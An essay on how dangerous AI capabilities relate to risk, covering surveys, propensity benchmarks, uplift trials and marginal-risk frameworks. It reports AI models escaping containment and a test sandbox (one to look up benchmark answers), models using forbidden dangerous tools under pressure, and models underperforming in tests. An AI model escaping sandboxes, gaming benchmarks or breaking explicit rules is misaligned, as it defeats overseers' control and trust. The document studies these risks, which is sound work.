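# Does a dangerous AI capability amount to a risk? The debate over how to weigh it

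## What turns a dangerous capability into a risk

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to serious harm, whether or not it ever does. The standard examples are breaking into computer systems and helping to make biological or chemical weapons, and deceiving people and evading human control are often included too. AI companies and government institutes test new models for these abilities, and the results inform decisions about who gets access and what safeguards to add, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. People have disagreed for years about what such a result means. Some think a sufficiently dangerous ability is reason enough to act. Others point out that almost any useful tool has dangerous uses, so knowing what it can do settles little without knowing who would use it, for what, and against which defences.

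### Two entries for one danger

A June 2026 survey shows how easily a capability can be confused with the harm it could cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 AI experts on 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" at 21.5%, and from a separate entry covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm at 21.0%. It seems odd that the capabilities have their own entry, rated half a point higher, since cyberattacks and weapons are a large part of what makes them dangerous.

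The definition of catastrophe matters here because it covered very different events, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, and intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. A severe hurricane can exceed the financial threshold. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

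The 21.5% figure is the experts' estimate of how likely the category was to end in catastrophe, so it already accounts for the harm. They were not asked how likely AI was to acquire the capabilities. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* treated the figure roughly as if they had been, putting the chance that AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a huge scale at one in five.

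The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database of more than 1,700 risks from earlier frameworks. Its category 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers systems that develop, obtain or receive abilities that "increase their potential to cause mass harm". The listed means of harm include cyber-offence, building or acquiring weapons, deception, manipulation, political strategy, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself). Under the definition, the harm can come from malicious people, misaligned systems (those pursuing goals that conflict with human goals) or system failure. Category 4.3, on cyberattacks and weapons, covers only people who use AI as a tool.

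So the capabilities figure, unlike the weapons figure, could include catastrophes that no human attacker intended and those caused by means such as political manipulation, which involve no weapon or cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction in a footnote, but concede that an AI that helped someone synthesise a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both entries.

The half-point difference between the two averages does not show how much misalignment and accident add to the risk. The entries overlap without one containing the other, and each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so the averages come from partly different people. The 95% confidence intervals are also nearly the same, at 16.9% to 26.4% for capabilities and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. Misaligned AI has a separate entry, at about 17%, and the Repository's definition of it includes dangerous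 capabilities as one of the causes. With cost-effective mitigations in place, the experts lowered both the capabilities figure and the weapons figure to 12%. They probably gave much the same answer to a question about a source of harm and a question about a kind of harm, and neither answer is an estimate of what a capability does by itself.

### How an ability becomes a harm

Risk usually means the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. A capability can raise both, but by how much depends on a threat model, meaning a specific account of who would cause the harm, by what steps, with what resources and against what defences. The claim that a model can write malware describes only a capability. Analysts can start to estimate probabilities once they have the beginnings of a threat model, such as a criminal gang with no programmers of its own using the model to attack hospitals that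 run old software.

The other term that does a lot of work is propensity: how likely a model is to use a capability in a given situation, as opposed to whether it can. Its role changes with the kind of harm. For misuse, where a person employs the model as a tool, the likelihood breaks down roughly like this, with each factor conditional on the ones before it:

P(harm) = P(someone tries) × P(the model helps) × P(the plan works with that help) × P(defences fail)

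The first factor covers intent, which is entirely the person's, and the third covers capability. The model's propensity matters only in the second factor, as willingness to help. A model with no tendency to cause harm unprompted can still score close to 1 on that factor.

Those two factors can differ widely in the same model, as they did in Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes for AI security tested its hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was well behind the leading American models but helped with exploit development and offensive operations without any pushback.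 Its usefulness to an attacker depends on the product of the two factors, so a weaker model that always helps may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. Even if Moonshot had trained it to refuse, a determined user could train the refusals away. For open models, the second factor therefore tends towards 1, and the risk depends more on capability.

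In autonomous harm no person needs to want anything bad. A model pursuing some task takes a harmful course by itself, and the breakdown becomes:

P(harm) = P(the situation arises) × P(the model takes the harmful course) × P(it can carry it through) × P(safeguards fail)

A dangerous capability becomes a risk when the model also has a propensity to use it. Propensity is a rate per run, so the number of runs matters too. A model that takes the harmful course once in ten thousand suitable situations will make about a hundred attempts if it meets a million of them. Axios reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model with both the capability and the propensity broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A model doesn't have to be the most capable one available to do this. Kimi K3, which trailed the other models on ExploitBench, escaped a test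 sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

### Measuring propensity apart from capability

Most safety tests measure what a model can do. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to hold ability constant and measure inclination instead. They gave each model simulated tools for tasks well beyond its own ability and recorded which tools it used.

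Each of the 5,874 scenarios gives a model, acting as an agent, a task in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security or self-proliferation. The model has a safe tool for the task and another that uses a dangerous capability. The instructions forbid using the dangerous tool and describe the damage it would do. Every call to the safe tool returns an error, with a notice that the fault lies in the background system and not in anything the model did. The model then receives up to twelve increasingly intense messages, from increasingly senior senders, pressuring it over matters such as a deadline, lost revenue or its own replacement. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point.

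Across twelve models, the average score was 18.6% without pressure messages and 46.9% with them. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 scored lowest, at 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 79.0%. The most instructive result is probably that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 3.7% without pressure and 77.8% with it. Anyone who had tested that model only without pressure would have called it one of the safest of the twelve. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, they answered "no" more than 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the scores.

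The tools' names also mattered, and much of the apparent caution was a reaction to alarming words. In one example, the researchers replaced a tool name that referred to forced privilege escalation with one that referred to direct log access, leaving the tool's function and the warnings about it unchanged. With harmless names like this throughout, the average score under pressure rose to 64.2%, and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

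Sehwag and colleagues also compared each model's propensity with its rating on LMArena, a public ranking of general language ability. The correlation was about 0.10, so general ability accounts for around 1% of the variation in propensity. The paper's text and its figure caption give opposite directions for the relationship, but with twelve models and such a small correlation, the direction means little. A general capability score therefore does little to predict how a model will behave under pressure. However, LMArena doesn't measure skill at hacking or biology, so the result doesn't show whether models that are better at attacks are also more inclined to carry them out.

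The scores aren't estimates of real-world frequency either. In the benchmark, the safe tool is permanently broken, so a model can finish its job only by breaking the rules, and most real work isn't like that. In the formula for autonomous harm, the benchmark is evidence about the second factor, but it doesn't measure how often such situations arise. All twelve models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. The method should still apply to newer models, as should the finding that one model's propensity can differ twentyfold between two situations.

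### Whether safety belongs to the model

That last finding bears on an older argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), they disputed the assumption that one can tell whether a model is safe by examining it. They argued that safety depends on the setting in which people use the model, and that the model usually lacks information about that setting.

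Phishing is the use of deceptive emails to get people to open a malicious link or attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a particular person from public information. But the email itself is ordinary. It mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click on something. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model isn't shown that page. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all.

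Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument about biological weapons. They wrote that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting the materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. A model might help with those steps, but most of the questions a bioterrorist would need to ask would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping one. Disinformation is an even stranger case, because it needn't involve falsehood. They cited research finding that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading frame afterwards.

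They limited the claim mainly to misuse, including seemingly harmless misuse such as cheating on homework, and thought it applied less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They also allowed exceptions for material that is objectionable however it is used, namely sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader objected that a model can't tell whether the subject consented, so it can only refuse all nudity. They added that many developers make this trade and that it is worth making, since users lose far less when a model refuses nudes than when it refuses emails.

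This correction shifts the question from what models can know to how much is lost by restricting them. Blocking a dangerous use at the level of the model always blocks some innocent uses too, and what matters is how many and how valuable they are. For email, the loss would be far too great. For biology, it depends on how narrow the dangerous part is, and the case for blocking is weakest if the boundary is drawn around "all of bioengineering". A developer could refuse detailed help with making a known pathogen more transmissible and turn away only a small group of legitimate researchers, some of whom could get access by another route. An attacker could still ask general questions, so the protection would be partial, but it may be worth having if few legitimate uses are lost.

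The argument also assumes that the user gives the model one piece of the task at a time, which was the normal way to use a model in early 2024. An agent that researches the target, writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the context. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because a careful attacker can split the work between sessions, though that takes more time and effort.

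From all this Narayanan and Kapoor drew four recommendations:

- Put the main defences outside the model, at the places where attacks land. Against phishing that means email scanners and lists of malicious addresses.
- Judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.
- Stop using red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm) to find out whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. Use it for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.
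- Have outsiders lead that work. A developer that builds the best possible attack system may discover a danger it can't fix, and would then have to release the model knowingly or not at all.

In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepted a number of their points but rejected the blanket form of their claim. He wrote that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the surrounding system or the deployment, and that each case requires care in choosing. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had said that aligning models wasn't useless, and O'Keefe didn't claim that it was enough. But O'Keefe asked where a given effort does the most good rather than where safety resides, which is the better question for anyone who has to make a decision. Work on the model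 can be worthwhile even when the risk depends on context, just as seat belts make sense even though the danger of a car depends on the road and the driver.

The MIT and Queensland survey offers some support for putting safeguards on the model or its immediate system. Saeri and colleagues reason that because one model can serve for hacking, disinformation and weapons work, a measure applied there can reduce many harms at once, while action by deployers and users would come too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst. Narayanan and Kapoor advise nearly the opposite, which is to put defences where attacks land. They seem right about phishing, since email filters exist and have improved for two decades. But there is no equivalent filter for an engineered pathogen, and defences at the point of attack start working only after people are ill.

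PropensityBench also has evidence for both sides. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 3.7% to 77.8% when the situation changed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that safety is a fixed property of the model. But in identical scenarios, o3 scored 10.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%, so at least for autonomous harm, a developer can change the risk by changing the model.

### Taking the hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

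Moonshot's next release provided a rough practical test of the dispute. In October 2026 the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with a great deal of further training. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot removed cyber-related data and exercises from the training and kept general coding skills. The company also trained a version without these cuts. Constantin reported that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the older K3 33.3%.

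Moonshot made the model less capable than the version it might have released, doubling the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. Changing the model itself is one of the few interventions available for an open-weight release, because nobody can recall the weights or monitor users' queries, which Narayanan and Kapoor counted as a safety advantage of closed models. Removing knowledge should also last longer than adding refusals, because a user who wants the knowledge back has to supply the missing training, which is harder than removing refusals. A well-equipped group could presumably still do that training.

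The comparison with K3 is much less reassuring. The uncut version gained 57.2 percentage points over its predecessor, and the released version gained 47.7 without the hacking material. About five-sixths of the improvement in hacking therefore came with general training. The argument about phishing applies here too. Exploiting a software flaw draws on the same skills as finding and fixing one, and a developer can't remove those skills without making the model worse at programming, which is what its customers want it for.

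The cut did keep Moonshot's model behind a competitor's. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Without the cut, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have passed that model with 90.5%. It now scores 81%, so it gives attackers less than a model they can already download. It still helps anyone who uses it considerably, including defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

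## Testing what a model can do, and how far to trust a low result

Moonshot's scores for Kimi, like all capability scores, depend partly on how the testers ran the test. A model that completes a network attack has shown that it can, but one that fails may have the ability if the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or a badly worded request. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability. Testers try to draw out a model's abilities through prompts, tools, computing budget and further training, which is called elicitation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the means of access, the tools and the computing budget among the conditions that identify what a test has measured.

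A test can also overstate what a model can do if the model saw the answers in training or can guess them. This is a problem for quizzes, but much less so for a task like breaking into a network.

### Why scores come out low

Small changes in how testers pose a question can have a large effect on a model's score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering multiple-choice answers shifted accuracy by 13% to 75%, and other work in which accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. On longer tasks, the surrounding software also matters, because a model that can't run code or keep notes may fail at a task it could do with those tools.

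Refusals also hide ability. A model that declines to answer scores zero even if it knows the answer, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can use the model's full ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that, in the two families of open models it covers, the difference between what a model shows with its safeguards on and what it can do without them grew with model size.

A low result may also miss what a model could do after training that the testers never tried. Further training made Kimi K3's successor much better at hacking, even when the hacking material was left out. Few attackers could pay for that much training, but K3's weights are public, so testing the version Moonshot released doesn't show what K3 could do after someone else trains it further. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or underperform in tests, which can lower the score further.

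Most risk evaluations probably underestimate the worst a model could do. Testers can reduce this error by using a "helpful-only" version of the model (one not trained to refuse requests), giving it tools, and making small changes to its weights or internal activations to see whether hidden abilities appear. None of these methods yet gives a high-confidence estimate of the worst case.

### What a larger budget brings out

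The best measurements are of how computing budget affects results. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to keep tests affordable and comparable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular examined how this cap affects hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a criminal could easily afford a larger budget than many testers allow.

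The token cap also affects estimates of the longest tasks a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that take an expert about 14 hours, at the same reliability.

AISI's hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack through a long chain of steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The same checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These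 rates are rough because each comes from only ten attempts. A result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Token budget also appeared to limit performance here. No model finished The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens, and AISI, which allowed up to 100 million, thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that. But in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos Preview's average progress through the 32 steps levelled off within the token budgets tested, while three of the five models they examined were still improving at the limit. More tokens might therefore help the weaker models more than the strongest one, at least on The Last Ones.

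McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, also ran six models on five tests outside hacking. They raised the budget from its usual published level to between 5 million and 30 million tokens, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The average gains from the larger budget were:

| Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 |
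| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, and the gains varied widely between models. Still, the gains differ too much between tests for testers to correct for a small budget with a standard adjustment, such as adding ten points to a low score. They have to raise the budget and see whether the score changes.

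Part of the explanation seems to be whether a model can find out that it is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 when it learned after each submission whether the answer was correct. Even the smaller gain overstates what a real user would get, since the researchers counted a question as solved if any submission was right, and a user would have to pick one. A hacker often gets this kind of feedback without extra effort, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Someone growing a virus may wait days to learn that a step has failed, so I expect extra computing to help less there.

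### Thirty failures in a row

Chance alone can also make a low score look safer than it is. Take an invented case, purely as an illustration, in which a model fails a task in 30 out of 30 independent attempts. If its true success rate per attempt is *p*, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

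The testers have seen no successes at all, and yet they can't exclude a success rate of nearly one in ten. An attacker with that success rate who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.095)²⁰ ≈ 86%

This is the pessimistic end of the range, and the true rate may well be zero. But "it never worked" is weaker evidence than it sounds. The testers would need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper bound down to 1% per attempt, and at that rate 20 attempts would still have an 18% chance of at least one success. At AISI's average of $10 a run, 299 attempts would cost about $3,000 per task.

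The calculation assumes that an attacker can fail repeatedly without consequences. That is roughly true for someone trying exploits on their own copy of a program, but not for someone trying them on a hospital's live network, where the first few attempts may set off an alarm. The calculation also assumes that the testing conditions stay the same. If the token budget was too small for the task, the testers could record thousands of failures and learn very little about how the model would do with a larger budget.

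### From good answers to working hands

The opposite mistake is to treat a high score as proof that people could use the model to do the task. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But experts who knew what to ask wrote the questions, and answering them required no lab work.

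Uplift trials try to measure how much better people do with a model than without it, which is what matters for misuse. Researchers usually assign people at random to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups get the same task, and experts score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model.

Early trials asked people to write plans for a biological attack, and found little evidence that language models helped. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a trial of 36 people working in small teams, which found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without language models. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. These results are now mostly of historical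 interest because the models are long out of date. The models in RAND's trial also refused some requests, so the trial partly measured their safeguards.

Later trials had different results. In Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and one group used Claude models with the safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave that group much higher scores and found substantially fewer critical failures in its plans, especially with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's 2026 trial involved 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet earned 37%, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

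Novices gain even more on biology tasks that they can do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that, across eight sets of such tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. The models working alone did better than the novices using them. The novices were therefore not getting the models' full ability, which is another kind of elicitation problem.

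Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's new model or Kimi K3. Experts scored the plans against 14 indicators of success, but no one tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the trial therefore doesn't capture practical skill or access to materials, and it has begun laboratory trials.

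### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, run by the research group Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructor, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

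The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference on that measure.

The detailed results are more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Those with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped modestly or not at all, and a large effect is unlikely.

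Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is reasonable evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The participants' trouble with the models also limits what one can infer from the result. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded an image for help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, which seems right because the trial measured what untrained people got out of 2025 models after a four-hour course. A patient attacker with a 2026 model could do better.

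In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that even a large gain in laboratory skill wouldn't increase risk by the same proportion.

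### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about these trials concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognizing unhealthy cells by how a culture looks. If biology depends heavily on such skills, a model that only produces text can't help a novice much.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that this barrier is weaker than safety assessments assume, and that relying on it creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also asked three 2024 models about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

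I find the first half of that argument more convincing than the second. The bomber shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills, but we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed. Laboratory work also takes more than accurate guidance. No novice in their study tried to carry out the instructions, whereas the Active Site participants attempted comparable work and mostly failed. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and judging the health of cells may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which would fit the popularity of YouTube.

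Yet the same trial partly supports Brent and McKelvey. Novices supposedly couldn't learn cell culture without a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Similarly, in a 2024 Anthropic pilot, all eight people doing basic laboratory work did surprisingly well, and the model made no visible difference. Many more people in the trial failed at assembling DNA, where part of the difficulty was choosing the right sequences and reagents. Better models could plausibly supply that knowledge, since it can be written down.

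If novices can learn the manual skills from videos, the danger is greater than the sceptics think, but models add less to it because people can learn those skills without them. Models would then help mainly with planning and troubleshooting, and the 2025 trial may provide little evidence of how well current models do either.

### What testers can conclude

A low score shows only that these testers, with this budget and this many attempts, couldn't get the model to do the task. It becomes decent evidence that the model can't do the task if the score has stopped rising as the budget grows, and if the testers have also removed the model's refusals and tried some further training. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for this purpose. Even a careful negative result applies only to attackers with resources similar to the testers', and for an open-weight model it may no longer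 hold once someone trains the model further.

The meaning of a high score depends on whether the model or a person would carry out the harmful task. On a cyber range, the model carries out the attack itself, so a success is fairly direct evidence that it could attack a similar network. But AISI's ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with access, so completing one doesn't show that it could break into a well-guarded company. In biology, a high quiz score shows that the model has useful knowledge, but testers need a trial with people to support any claim about what people could do with that knowledge.

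A trial's result also depends on who takes part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. A null result with novices therefore can't rule out that the model helps other users. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months and starting now to design trials with expert participants. It adds that nobody yet knows whether the trials overstate or understate the effect of models outside the laboratory.

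## Measuring added risk against a baseline

The uplift trials measured how much a model improved performance on a single task. Marginal risk applies the same idea to society as a whole. It is the risk a model adds to some baseline, while absolute risk is the total, including the baseline. The two measures can support opposite decisions, because a model can add very little to a very large danger.

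Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk, though choosing the baseline is hard. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the absolute probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, but that comparisons can still be meaningful when the absolute numbers are uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes comparing an AI system with the process it replaces when an organisation has no reliable way to check the results of either.

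### Six steps for open models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted threat modelling from computer security to the misuse of open-weight models. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
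4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning anything open models add to that risk or do to get past those defences.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps help explain why people in the debate were addressing different questions. Some researchers showed that open models gave accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both were right, but the first group was describing a threat and the second was asking about the existing risk.

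Kapoor and colleagues then reviewed seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons. They found six too incomplete to show that open models had increased the risk, though they didn't call those studies wrong. The gaps don't show that the risk was low, either.

They also admitted that the framework has limits. It leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and the downsides of withholding it, so it can't settle whether to release one. It covers only risks that someone has already thought of. It can show that developers and online platforms need to act together, but it can't ensure that they do.

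### Software flaws and intimate images in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, with opposite results. The first was the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. The potential attackers were lone hackers, small groups and states. They already had an advantage, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw while defenders have to guard against all of them. They also had tools, including Metasploit, a free program for testing security, and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. Defenders could run the same tools before attackers did, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one failure didn't expose everything.

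There was little evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models. Closed models were easier to monitor, but monitoring might not have helped much, because security teams also look for flaws and a developer can't easily tell which users mean harm. Defence also looked manageable, since language models could extend fuzzing and help explain malware, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

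They concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved.

The second example was sexual images of real people, altered or generated without their consent. This was an old problem too. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open image models added a lot to the risk, because someone could train one to depict a particular person, and once that version was available, people with no special skill could use it. Several real incidents also provided direct evidence of harm.

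Defence was much harder here. Some of the models could run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread wasn't feasible. Platforms could remove the images and the models tailored to produce them, but users could move to anonymous or encrypted services. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. So the existence of an older tool doesn't by itself make the marginal risk small, because a new tool can make the same harm cheaper and let many more people cause it.

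### Running the steps again in 2026

For software flaws, the first three steps have changed less than the fourth. Kimi K3 helped testers develop exploits without refusing, and its successor is much better at exploiting real flaws. Exploiting a flaw is a different task from finding one, and Kapoor and colleagues warned against lumping cyber threats together. But each flaw is more useful to an attacker if a model can turn it into an attack. These test results show a large addition to what an attacker could already do with Metasploit and a fuzzer, though they don't measure how much harm open models have caused.

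Closed models have advanced further. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and restricted the new model's release. AISI later found that a newer version could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

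The fifth step is still somewhat reassuring, because the same abilities help defenders. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 example of defence was work that used language models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool. Anthropic now lists OSS-Fuzz among the cyber evaluations on which Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5, and both defenders and attackers want a model that does well on it.

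The old conclusion looks weakest in the assumptions of the sixth step. Restricting a model can give defenders better tools for a while, provided they are the ones who get access, but an open-weight release gives the tools to everyone at once. After a flaw is found, someone also has to write a fix, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Making flaws easier to find therefore probably helps a large software company more than a hospital with old machines and no security staff. It is also hard to assume a stable balance between attackers and defenders when hacking skill can improve as much as it did from one Moonshot model to the next.

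The 2024 conclusion that marginal risk was low therefore no longer follows, and what should replace it depends on the baseline. Kimi K3.1 Pro adds a great deal to the tools available in 2023 but little, at least on Moonshot's test, to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download and which did slightly better.

### How small increases add up

Alaga and Chen named these two comparisons in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they meant.

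The choice matters because a post-AI baseline rises with every release. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer may release a model if it raises the risk by no more than 5%, and that ten models in a row each add exactly 5% to the level left by the one before. Every model passes. After ten of them the risk stands at

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

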